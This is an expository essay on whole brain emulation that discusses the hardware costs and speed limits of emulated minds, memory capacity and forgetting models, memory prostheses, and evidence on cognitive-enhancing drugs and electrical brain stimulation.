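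Memory is then the larger problem. The synapses' strengths and internal states take up about 2 petabytes, and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs roughly 20,000 chips to fit. At $2 an hour each, they cost $40,000 an hour. At a speed factor of 5, that comes to $8,000 per subjective hour, compared with the $200 or so the memo assumes for a senior knowledge worker. These figures depend on deleting many of the weakest synapses to save memory, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. Without the deletions, the estimate doubles to 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour.

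Hanson is far more optimistic. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. An hour of subjective time would then cost the same at any speed in that range.

*Scales*, a chapter of his book, gives two reasons for the upper end. The first is that neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, some ten billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, an emulation could run a million times faster than a brain. The second is that signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, but through electronics at about half the speed of light. In a machine the size of a brain, they would arrive between one million and 300 million times sooner.

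These estimates differ from the memo's mainly because they are for different machines. The memo describes general-purpose chips in today's data centres, each shared by millions of neurons. Hanson imagines hardware designed for emulation, perhaps a century from now, with enough circuits to simulate all the neurons at once.

Physical size alone explains much of the gap. A data centre 150 metres long is about a thousand times longer than a brain, so its signals have to travel about a thousand times further. This lowers the speed-up limit set by the fastest nerve fibres from over a million to about a thousand.

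Memory also matters. As Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains, Hanson divides the cost of an emulation into computing, which rises with speed, and memory, which doesn't:

cost per clock hour = M + C × s

M is the cost of memory, C is the cost of computing at human speed, and s is the emulation's speed as a multiple of human speed. Total cost is roughly proportional to speed only when C × s is much larger than M. Hanson estimated from the prices of the time that memory and computing would cost the same at about one ten-billionth of human speed, so memory would hardly matter for an emulation at human speed. On the memo's figures, the two costs are equal at about four times human speed. Below that speed, running faster costs almost nothing extra, because the chips are already needed to hold the synapses.

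The two calculations probably assume different kinds of memory. An emulation that takes centuries over a single thought could be stored on cheap hard disks, but one that runs at human speed needs its synapse data in the expensive memory attached to the processors.

Energy is a further obstacle to very high speeds. In Schöfmann and colleagues' fastest runs, delivering one spike to one synapse took about 13 billionths of a joule. If each of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses received one spike per second, an equally efficient emulation running in real time would use about 2.2 megawatts. At a speed factor of 1,000 it would need 2.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. At a factor of a million it would need more than half of the electricity the world now generates. An emulation of a full-size brain would probably need even more power, since its spikes would have to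 travel further than those in a small circuit.

*Scales* acknowledges that energy and cooling could lower the maximum speed. Hanson's answer is reversible computing, in which hardware recovers most of the energy each operation uses. He expects it to let emulations use much less energy than brains, but nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near the scale needed.

A speed factor of 5 looks possible with existing kinds of hardware, if software improves as much as the memo expects. A factor of 1,000 would probably require compact, specialised machines that use much less energy. No known physics rules out a factor of a million, but the argument for it depends on multiplying the limits of single components and assuming that a complete machine could approach them.

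### What speed alone buys

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. By that standard, an emulated chess player at a speed factor of 1,000 is no better at chess than before. It would still win many more timed games, because four seconds on the clock would give it more than an hour to think.

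The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge makes a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He describes a mind that merely thinks faster as weakly superhuman, and expects strong superhumanity to be profoundly different. To illustrate, he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He adds that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

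A dog's mind run faster would still lack the abilities that some problems require. Extra time would help a human more, because people can write down intermediate results, check them and build on them. Many problems that look too hard for people just take a long time to solve. Human abilities have grown enormously since the Stone Age with little change in the brain, but that took billions of people who taught and corrected each other. Nobody knows how far a single mind would get in ten thousand years, or whether it would keep making progress at all.

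Weak superhumanity could still matter a great deal. In the same essay, Vinge imagines someone locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner, within years of subjective time, would come up with "helpful advice" for the captors that led to the prisoner's freedom.

Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running just 10% faster than an equally able rival gains more than a month on it every year. By contrast, the essay *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) doubts that thinking speed does much to limit how many good ideas people have, though it takes emulation seriously for other reasons.

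Speed helps only with the part of a task that consists of thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the same limit for programs that run partly on many processors at once, and Sotala gives his formula. Applied to a project of which a fraction p is thinking, it says that a speed factor of s shortens the project by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A ten-month project with nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for an experiment has a p of 0.9. At a speed factor of 1,000, the thinking takes less than seven hours, but the experiment still takes a month. The formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. Even infinite speed would shorten the project only tenfold. The same emulation would finish about 91 times faster if 99% of the work were thinking, but only about twice as fast if half of it were. Pure mathematics would speed up far more than testing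 drugs on patients, because the patients would still take just as long to recover.

An emulation also has to wait for other software, which doesn't speed up with it. At a speed factor of 1,000, a one-minute calculation takes almost 17 subjective hours. An emulated engineer who relies heavily on simulations might therefore gain little from running faster.

For many jobs, extra copies would work as well as extra speed. If cost is proportional to speed, one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed costs as much as a thousand copies at human speed, and either gives a thousand hours of thought per hour. The fast emulation doesn't have to coordinate with anyone and is better for long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, while the copies are better for work that divides easily. This helps explain why Hanson thinks speed by itself should not add much to economic growth,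 even though he expects a typical emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed.

### Waiting and isolation

The emulation in the example would live through 83 subjective years while its experiment runs for a month. The writer Gwern explores this problem in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* using a sealed room from the cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*, where a year passes inside for every day outside.

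Gwern concludes that such a room would be surprisingly useless. Its occupants couldn't order a spare part, email an expert or show a prototype to customers. Researchers would lack the outside criticism that stops people from spending months on a bad idea. Occupants would also come out a year older, so someone who used the room to earn a dozen PhDs would spend the best years of their life in what amounts to a prison. The room would mainly appeal to people competing to be first, such as traders or programmers whose employers would pay millions for a year's lead.

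An emulation escapes many of these drawbacks. It could stay connected to the outside world, although at a speed factor of 365, a web page that takes one second to load would seem to the emulation to take six minutes. While it waited, it could slow down to real time, be paused, or switch to other work. In the ten-month example, the emulation could do the thinking for about 110 similar projects during the month that the first experiment takes. Each project would still take at least a month, but many more would get done if there were enough suitable projects and laboratories.

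These escapes don't remove the need for company. Most people would find years of waiting for replies very hard, however interesting the work. Running a whole group at the same speed would give them company, but it multiplies the cost and leaves the group prone to the shared mistakes that worry Gwern. There is no good human evidence on how people would cope, because even prisoners and polar researchers, who experience isolation, don't live with an outside world that has almost stopped.

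### Conversation between different speeds

A fast emulation would find ordinary people very slow to talk to. At a speed factor of 1,000, a sentence that takes a person ten seconds to say would seem to the emulation to last almost three hours. It could write letters instead. Unlike most other enhancements, speed is easy to reduce temporarily, so the emulation could also run at human speed for a meeting, though it would fall behind its faster colleagues.

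Emulations that run equally fast can talk normally only if they are close together. Hanson reckons that meetings in virtual reality work well as long as the signal delay is shorter than a person's reaction time, so emulations running 1,000 times faster than a person would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other. This assumes a reaction time of a tenth of a subjective second, which at that speed is 100 microseconds of real time, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. At a million times faster, the limit is 15 metres. An emulation in London running 1,000 times faster than a person would wait at least 37 subjective seconds for even an immediate reply from New York.

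Hanson therefore expects emulations to settle into a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the next, so that most of them could work with others running at the same speed. He thinks the faster ones would have higher status and that the speed groups would become something like social classes. This forecast depends on his assumption that high speeds are affordable. If five times human speed is the practical limit, differences in speed would be at most a nuisance.

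### A body at the wrong speed

Brains rely on fast feedback to control the body. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain corrects the movement partway through, using signals from the eyes and muscles that arrive within a fraction of a second. If an emulation running at a speed factor of 1,000 controlled a human-sized robot, a half-second reach would take more than eight subjective minutes. Its reflexes and sense of balance would be useless, and it would have to plan each movement deliberately in advance.

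A smaller body would suit a sped-up emulation better, because short limbs can move back and forth faster than long ones. Hanson estimates that the natural height for a body is inversely proportional to speed, so an emulation running 1,000 times faster than real time would want one about a millimetre tall. Wind would seem stronger to it and gravity weaker. At that speed, an emulation with a body 1.7 millimetres tall would experience a fall from its own height as lasting about 19 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for a person 1.7 metres tall. A body that small would also be of little use for work on human-sized objects, such as moving furniture or repairing a microscope.

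A virtual body avoids the mismatch because the computer can speed it up along with the brain. Most of the office work that Hanson imagines would need only a virtual body. But the computer then has to simulate the body and its surroundings faster too, and tasks in the physical world still happen at the speed of the people or machines that do them.

### Ageing in subjective time

Gwern argues that an emulation could complete a dozen PhDs, which would take up a person's best years, because it does not age physically. Its mind would still accumulate experience at the faster rate. At a speed factor of 1,000, a forty-year career takes about two weeks of real time. One benefit is that the emulation's training would not go out of date, since its profession would barely change in two weeks.

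Nobody knows how long a human mind can keep working well. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At the million-fold speed of his example, three weeks is more than 57,000 subjective years, far longer than we have reason to expect a mind to last. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. At a speed factor of 1,000, three subjective centuries take less than four months of outside time.

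## Expanding memory capacity and retention

An emulation that lived for several subjective centuries would have far more to remember than any human, and running faster would not help it remember. "More memory" could mean any of four improvements:

- more storage, so that the brain can hold more at once
- longer retention, so that memories last longer
- better retrieval, so that the emulation can find a memory when it needs it
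- a larger working memory, so that it can keep more in mind at a time, such as the digits of a phone number while dialling

Retrieval and working memory are the most obvious limits on human memory. Most adults can keep only about four unrelated items in mind, and they often fail to recall things that they would recognise at once. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, describes an explanation for this gap between recall and recognition. When people try to recall a list of words, each word brings to mind the one whose pattern of neural activity overlaps most with its own, until they start looping through words they have already recalled. The model predicts that people with p words in memory will recall about √(3πp/2) of them. That is 22 words out of 100 and 43 out of 400, so storing four times as many words only doubles recall.

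Some memories that seem lost are still in the brain. According to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, mice with amnesia for a frightening place froze in fear when researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during the original experience.

It is hard to tell whether storage capacity limits human memory. No one is known to have become unable to learn because their brain was full. But a full brain might still form new memories while losing old ones, so people would experience the shortage as forgetting.

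Working memory depends on ongoing neural activity more than on stored synaptic strengths, so extra storage would probably not enlarge it. Sotala suggests that more parallel processing could provide something like a larger working memory, but nobody knows how to add that processing to a human brain.

### How synapses hold memories

Most models store memories in the strengths of synapses. Each memory changes many synapses and each synapse contributes to many memories, so memories can interfere with each other long before any synapse reaches its limit.

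A Hopfield network is a simple example. Every neuron is connected to every other and is either active (+1) or inactive (−1). To store a pattern, the network multiplies the values of each pair of neurons and adds the result to the strength of their connection. To recall it, the network starts from an incomplete or damaged version. Each neuron in turn adds up its inputs, weighted by connection strength, and becomes active if the total is positive or inactive if it is negative.

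Suppose a network of four neurons stores three patterns, one after another: A = (+1, +1, −1, −1), B = (+1, −1, +1, −1) and C = (+1, −1, −1, +1).

| Connection between neurons | After A | After A and B | After A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The cue (+1, −1, −1, −1) is A with the second neuron wrong. If the network has stored only A, the second neuron's input is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it becomes active and the network recovers A. Once the network has also stored B, the second and third neurons both receive an input of 2, so the network recalls A if the second neuron updates first and B if the third does. After the network also stores C, the cue can lead to any of the three patterns, because it differs from each by one neuron.

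Fusi explains that a large Hopfield network can recall up to about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, or about 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* points out that beyond this limit, the network can retrieve none of its stored patterns. Human memory fades gradually instead, so the brain can't be a simple Hopfield network.

Doubling the network to 2,000 neurons doubles its capacity to 280 patterns but quadruples the number of synapses, from one million to four million. Capacity also depends on wiring in more realistic models. *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus* models CA3, a hippocampal region whose neurons connect heavily to each other. The number of patterns CA3 can retrieve is proportional to the number of modifiable synapses each neuron receives from the others, so adding neurons would not increase capacity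 unless each neuron also received more synapses.

### Why capacity is hard to state

The best-known estimate of a synapse's capacity comes from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They looked for places in the rat hippocampus where one nerve fibre forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how imprecisely the brain adjusts them.

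In 17 pairs from three rats, the two synapses in each pair were nearly identical in size. The standard deviation within a pair was typically 8.3% of the mean, while the largest synapses were 60 times the size of the smallest. Each size must be about 17% larger than the one below for an observer to tell them apart 69% of the time. About 26 such steps cover the whole range, since 1.17^26 is roughly 60. A synapse that can take any of 26 distinguishable sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

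Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the rat data with a different method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*. They found 24 distinguishable sizes, with a standard error of more than five, and 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports only 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals. If a human brain has 170 trillion synapses, the number assumed in the LessWrong memo, then estimates of 1.9 to 4.7 bits per synapse imply a total of about 40 to 100 terabytes.

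These totals describe how many distinct sets of synapse sizes a brain could have, which is different from how much it could remember. They leave out the information a brain can store by growing a synapse in one place and not another, but they also assume an observer who can read every synapse directly. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* stresses that what matters is how much a network can store and safely retrieve through the activity of its neurons. The Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons holds 140 patterns of 1,000 bits each in a million synapses, or 0.14 bits per synapse, even though each synapse can take well over 26 different values.

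A computer could store an emulation's synaptic strengths far more precisely than biology does, and over a wider range. This might increase memory capacity, because Fusi shows that limits on strength greatly reduce the capacity of simple synapses. Capacity grows in proportion to the number of independent synapses when their strengths are unlimited, but only with the logarithm of that number when they are limited.

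But removing the limits on synaptic strength has drawbacks. A Hopfield network has no such limits, and it loses all its memories together when it stores too many. Removing them from a scanned brain would therefore change how it forgets, as well as how much it holds. Very strong synapses could also drive its neurons far outside their normal range.

### Learning quickly or remembering for long

Overwriting is the main cause of forgetting in models with limited synapses. Suppose each synapse is either strong or weak, and each new memory resets it with probability q. The share of synapses that still record a given memory after t later ones is q(1 − q)^t.

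| Probability of change (q) | Immediately | After 10 more memories | After 100 more memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.05% | Practically none |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Synapses that change easily record an event strongly but soon lose it, while those that change less easily keep a weaker record for much longer. In this model, an emulation would forget nothing while paused, because forgetting depends on how many new memories are stored, not on how much time passes.

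The cascade model, which Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott published in 2005, eases the tradeoff by making each synapse harder to change with use. A synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength has several hidden levels of resistance to change. A synapse that has just become strong is easy to weaken again. If further memories push it in the same direction, it moves to deeper levels, where it is harder to weaken. The strength of a memory then falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of memories stored since, so after ten times as many new memories it has dropped to about a tenth instead of almost vanishing.

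In *Complex synapses as efficient memory systems*, Benna and Fusi (2015) improved on the cascade model by giving each synapse a chain of linked chemical processes, each slower than the one before. A change in strength gradually spreads down the chain, and the slow processes pull the strength back towards its older value. Memories then fade as 1/√t, so a memory becomes ten times weaker only when the number of memories stored after it grows a hundredfold. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, rather than with its square root as in the cascade model.

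Engineers could slow forgetting only up to a limit by redesigning the synapse alone. According to *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, Benna and Fusi showed that when synapses have a limited range of strengths, memories cannot fade more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the time since the memory was stored. This result assumes that each memory occurs only once, so a brain that reserved its most durable storage for things that recur might still exceed the limit.

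Animal experiments partly support these models. *Formation of an expanding memory representation in the hippocampus* (Vaidya, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked about 2,500 neurons in ten mice that spent a week learning where on a treadmill to expect a reward. It focused on place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location. About 35% of the cells active on the first day fired at the same location on the second, and 6% still did on the seventh. Cells became more stable with each day they were active, as in a cascade-type model.

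But the stable cells usually started each day with a weak response and regained their full response through new plasticity at the same location, rather than simply keeping their synaptic strengths. If human memories also depend on daily rebuilding, engineers would need to preserve the process that rebuilds them, since locking the synapses alone would not preserve a memory.

### Adding neurons can disturb old memories

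New neurons in a brain are useless until they connect to existing ones, and those connections change the circuits that hold old memories, whereas a new disk adds storage to a computer without changing the old files.

Rodents provide a natural test, because their hippocampus keeps producing neurons in adulthood. *Involvement of Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis in Learning and Forgetting* describes an experiment by Akers and colleagues, who gave mice electric shocks in an unfamiliar box. Adults still feared the box six weeks later, but pups, which produce many more new neurons, were already forgetting after a week. Increasing the production of neurons in adults after training made them forget more, and reducing it in pups helped them remember.

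Epp, Silva Mera and colleagues (2016), in *Neurogenesis-mediated forgetting minimizes proactive interference*, found that the forgetting caused by new neurons can be useful. They trained mice to find a platform hidden under cloudy water, then gave half of them running wheels for four weeks, which greatly increased how many new neurons they produced. The runners remembered where the platform was less well but learned a new location faster. Neither effect appeared when a drug and a genetic modification prevented the increase in neurons. Mice that produced fewer neurons than normal remembered the old location better and learned the new one more slowly. In a separate task with scents, extra neurons helped only when the new information contradicted the old.

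An earlier study of rats had found no such forgetting. In *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat*, Scott, Terstege and colleagues (2021) suspected that those rats had trained for too long. With shorter training, running led rats to forget in three different tasks. But the rats that ran were no quicker to learn reversed picture-and-location pairs on a touchscreen, so forgetting doesn't always make new learning easier.

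New neurons also seem to make memories less specific. In *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025) used radiation to cut neuron production in mice by about 80%. Two weeks after learning to fear one box, untreated mice also feared a different one, while the irradiated mice still feared only the original. Reducing neuron production kept the memory specific, but an animal that never generalises may miss a similar danger elsewhere.

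Researchers still disagree about how many new neurons adult humans produce, so new neurons may have little to do with natural forgetting in people. The rodent experiments are more informative about deliberately adding neurons to an emulation. An engineer could connect the new neurons more carefully than biology does, perhaps starting with very weak synapses. But to be useful, the neurons would have to influence the old circuits, and that influence is what disturbs memories in rodents.

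### People who remember almost every day

A few people can say what they did on almost any date in their adult lives. This ability, called highly superior autobiographical memory, shows that a human brain can retain far more personal detail than most do, even if there are evolutionary reasons why the ability is rare.

In 2012 Aurora LePort, James McGaugh and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, compared 11 people who had highly superior autobiographical memory with ordinary controls. The 11 were far better at remembering personal and public events but did about as well as the controls on most standard laboratory tests of memory. In a later study from the same group, people with the ability remembered the previous week no better than controls did, but they remembered more about events a month, a year and ten years earlier. They seem to learn much as other people do but forget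 less afterwards, perhaps partly because many of them habitually go over their memories.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory, who remember their own past in unusual detail, still form false memories. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 people with the ability and 38 controls. One test used lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", that left out an obvious companion, such as "sleep". People with the ability were as likely as the controls to falsely remember seeing the missing word. They also accepted false details after reading misleading accounts of events they had seen in photographs.

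Longer retention is a more plausible enhancement for an emulation than many others, because some people already have it and otherwise think normally. It would not make the emulation cleverer or its memories reliable, and it might be unpleasant. The first person with such retention whom McGaugh's group studied described her constant stream of memories as exhausting.

### Memory prostheses

Experiments with hippocampal prostheses test whether a machine can help the brain form memories. The volunteers are epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors can locate the source of their seizures. In a study published in 2018, Robert Hampson of Wake Forest University and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampal region CA3 and in CA1, the next region along, and built a model for each patient that predicted CA1's activity from CA3's. While the patient looked at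 a picture to be remembered, the device stimulated CA1 with the pattern that the model predicted for successful memory. The stimulation improved performance by about 37% when patients had to pick out the picture after a short delay, and by about 35% in a later recognition test.

In 2024 the same research programme reported a study of 14 patients that used a different model to try to strengthen memory for particular kinds of pictures, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and picture type, and improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figure was about 38%, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

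The prostheses are encouraging for emulation because they worked without anyone knowing what the patterns of activity meant. They reach only a few places in the brain, while an engineer could apply patterns to every neuron in an emulated hippocampus. But the prostheses add no storage; they help the brain record a memory in its existing synapses. Many of the patients already had poor memory, so the results are better evidence for repair than for enhancement. The declines also show that a pattern resembling the brain's own can still do harm.

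### Whether minds wear out with experience

Hanson limits an emulation's career to a few subjective centuries because he thinks brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt to particular environments. An old emulation could fall behind younger ones even if its abilities never declined. He also expects most working emulations to be near their peak, at a subjective age of 50 or more.

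A shortage of storage would not by itself cause this inflexibility. The synapse models that Fusi reviews can keep recording new memories indefinitely because old ones fade. The models lose their ability to learn only if too many synapses become permanently fixed.

Old knowledge can still get in the way, as it did for the mice that remembered the first platform too well. Artificial neural networks show a more general decline in learning. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-recognition tasks. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler network could achieve. The researchers prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units. The result makes Hanson's worry more plausible, but these networks learn by different rules from brains, so it can't show how long a human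 mind would last.

Evidence from human ageing can't settle the question either. Older people usually find it harder to learn new skills, but their brains have aged physically as well as gained experience. An emulation could leave out the physical ageing. Nobody has lived past 122, so a limit of a few centuries is a guess that could be much too low or much too high.

### Comparing the remedies

Restoring a younger copy is the surest way to recover lost flexibility, because it works even if no one understands why the flexibility was lost. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Sotala describes a short-term version, in which a copy saved when an emulation was rested replaces it when it is tired.

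The drawback of restoring an emulation from an earlier saved copy is that it loses everything it has learned since. After two centuries of legal practice, an emulation restored to its state at age 40 would be adaptable again but would not know current law. If it ran fast enough, it could retrain while little time passed for everyone else.

Slowing forgetting could make an emulation less flexible. If engineers do it by making synapses harder to change, the emulation will also learn less from each new experience. Even if they avoid that, old memories will last longer and interfere more with learning anything that contradicts them. Slowing forgetting moderately might suit an emulation whose work rarely changes, such as a historian of ancient Rome, better than one who has to keep up with new technology.

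An external store avoids this conflict because it does not alter the synapses. Hanson expects emulations to save audio-visual recordings of their lives. At one gigabyte per hour and 16 waking hours a day, two centuries of recordings would take about 1.2 petabytes, less than the 2 petabytes that the LessWrong memo allows for the emulation's synapses. The recordings could be kept on cheap disks and, unlike memories, would not change each time the emulation consulted them.

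A searchable store would also help with retrieval, which limits people more obviously than storage does. But the emulation would still have to realise there was something to look up, and its working memory would limit how much of the answer it could consider at once. The store would not replace expertise either, since an experienced doctor often recognises an illness before thinking of anything to search for.

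## What drugs and brain stimulation predict about tuning an emulation

People already use drugs and weak electric currents to do something like tuning their own brains, so researchers have tested this kind of enhancement on thousands of healthy adults. According to *Beyond attention*, a 2026 study of methylphenidate (Ritalin), 14% of people in a global survey had taken prescription drugs in the past year to improve their thinking, up from 5% in 2015.

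### How a drug or a current changes a setting

The best-known of these drugs act on dopamine, a neurotransmitter involved in movement, motivation and working memory. Neurons release dopamine, which binds to receptors on other cells until proteins called transporters pump it back. In a simplified model, the concentration of dopamine, c, changes at the rate

dc/dt = r − kc

where r is the rate of release and k measures how quickly the transporters work. The concentration settles at r/k, where release and removal balance. At that concentration, dopamine occupies a fraction c/(c + K) of the receptors, where K is the concentration that fills half of them.

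Bowman, Coghill and colleagues explain in *Not so smart?* (2023) that methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter, which lowers k. Amphetamine does the same and also makes neurons release more dopamine, which raises r. If c starts equal to K, dopamine fills half of the receptors. Halving k then doubles c and raises that share to two thirds.

An engineer could make the same change in an emulation by halving k in the program. A cruder option is to leave the dopamine alone and make each receptor's effect a third stronger. The two edits have the same average effect, but only halving k makes each burst of dopamine take twice as long to fade, so signals that used to be separate may run together.

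Copying the effects of some drugs would take more than one edit to the emulation. Modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, blocks the dopamine transporter. It also raises the neurotransmitter glutamate in some regions and lowers GABA, which inhibits neurons, in others.

Direct-current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp, which shifts the voltage of the neurons underneath by a fraction of a millivolt. Neurons already close to firing then fire a little more or less often, depending on the current's direction. Alternating-current stimulation uses a current that reverses many times a second to strengthen one of the brain's own rhythms. Magnetic stimulation uses pulses from a coil, which can be strong enough to make neurons fire. To imitate these methods in an emulation, an engineer could add a small constant to the neurons' input, add a wave to it, or insert the extra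 spikes directly.

### Average effects in healthy adults

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give the best overall picture. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single drug doses in people who were not short of sleep. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 trials that compared training during real stimulation with the same training during sham stimulation. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) covered 56 studies of alternating current stimulation.

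Because the studies used different tests, each meta-analysis expresses effects in standard deviations. An effect is the average score with the treatment minus the average without it, divided by how much scores typically vary between people. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so multiplying an effect by 15 gives a rough equivalent in IQ points.

| Treatment | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | IQ-style points |
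|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 2 |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 3 |
| Amphetamine | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 3 |
| Direct current with training | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.32 | 3 |
| Alternating current | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.21 | 2 |

An effect of 0.21 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The correlation between brain size and intelligence predicts at most about the same gain from a brain 10% larger.

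The conversion to IQ points depends on several assumptions. It treats a gain on a few laboratory tasks as a gain in general ability, though IQ tests combine many tasks. It also assumes that the volunteers' scores varied as much as the general population's. Most were in their twenties and many were students, so their scores probably varied less, which makes the effects look larger. If their standard deviation was 80% of the general population's, methylphenidate's 3 points would shrink to 2.5. The conversion could also understate a gain that extended to every test. If a drug raised scores on each of ten tests by 0.21 standard deviations, and the tests correlated with each other at 0.5, the total score would rise by 0.28 standard deviations, or about 4 points. Converting to IQ points also hides how briefly the gains last, since a drug wears off in hours and IQ is fairly stable for decades.

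The averages also combine quite different results. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 standard deviations (based on only four studies) and sustained attention by 0.42, but had almost no effect on switching between tasks. Modafinil's one clear benefit was a 0.28 standard deviation improvement in updating working memory.

Amphetamine's estimated effect is the same as methylphenidate's, but its margin of error is much wider, so we can't tell from the data whether it works. Roberts and colleagues nonetheless conclude that researchers can probably stop considering it as an enhancer. They also could not get usable data from 22 relevant papers, many of which reported no effect, so the true averages may be even lower than estimated.

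It is unclear whether gains on laboratory tests carry over to real work. Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students four short texts to study and an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10, and the differences were not statistically significant.

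This trial rules out a dramatic benefit, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. A trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. With 25 in each group, this one could reliably detect only effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more, nearly four times methylphenidate's average in the meta-analysis. The group that took the drug before the exam did score about 0.4 standard deviations above the placebo group.

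### More effort of lower quality

Bowman and colleagues tested the drugs on a task closer to difficult everyday work. Forty adults filled a virtual knapsack with items of various weights and values, trying to maximize the total value without exceeding a weight limit. Choosing the items with the most value per unit of weight often fails, because an item with a slightly lower ratio may make better use of the remaining weight allowance. Each person did the task in four sessions at least a week apart, taking methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo.

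The drugs didn't significantly change how often people found the best solution, which was about half the time, but the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. On methylphenidate, people spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem and moved items in or out about six more times. Amphetamine had similar effects, while the increases on modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant. With all three drugs, each move added less value on average. People's first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best solution, which suggests they searched less systematically.

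People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. This finding needs replication, because 40 people is a small sample for comparing individuals. Oddly, people who responded well to methylphenidate tended to respond badly to amphetamine, even though the two drugs work in similar ways.

Brain scans also suggest that stimulants affect motivation and wakefulness more than ability. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, analysed scans of 5,795 children, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. Stimulants were associated with differences in arousal and reward networks, and the overall pattern resembled the effect of longer sleep. The attention networks did not differ significantly, though the sample was large enough to detect a difference.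 *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* did find a change in a network linked to sustained attention, but that network overlaps with the one for arousal.

Among otherwise similar children, those who took stimulants had better school grades only if they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or slept too little. Doctors don't prescribe stimulants at random, so this comparison can't prove cause and effect. A trial of five adults by Kay and colleagues confirmed the changes in brain networks but did not test how well the participants thought.

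If stimulants mainly make up for lost sleep, they would do little for an emulation whose operators can swap it for a rested copy whenever it gets tired.

Persistence still helps in some jobs. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that stimulants improve focus but reduce wandering thought and awareness of one's surroundings. That trade-off might suit an emulation that checks invoices, but the knapsack results suggest it wouldn't suit one that plans delivery routes, where more effort doesn't make up for a poorer method.

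### Trouble replicating electrical stimulation

The evidence for electrical stimulation is weaker than the average effects suggest. In the trials that Wang and colleagues combined, direct current clearly improved performance on tasks people had practised. The effect on other working-memory tasks was smaller and not statistically significant, though the difference between the two effects wasn't significant either. If the benefit is specific to practised tasks, the current helps people learn a task but doesn't enlarge their working memory.

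Lee and colleagues found that alternating current improved accuracy but not reaction time. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers left disappointing results unpublished.

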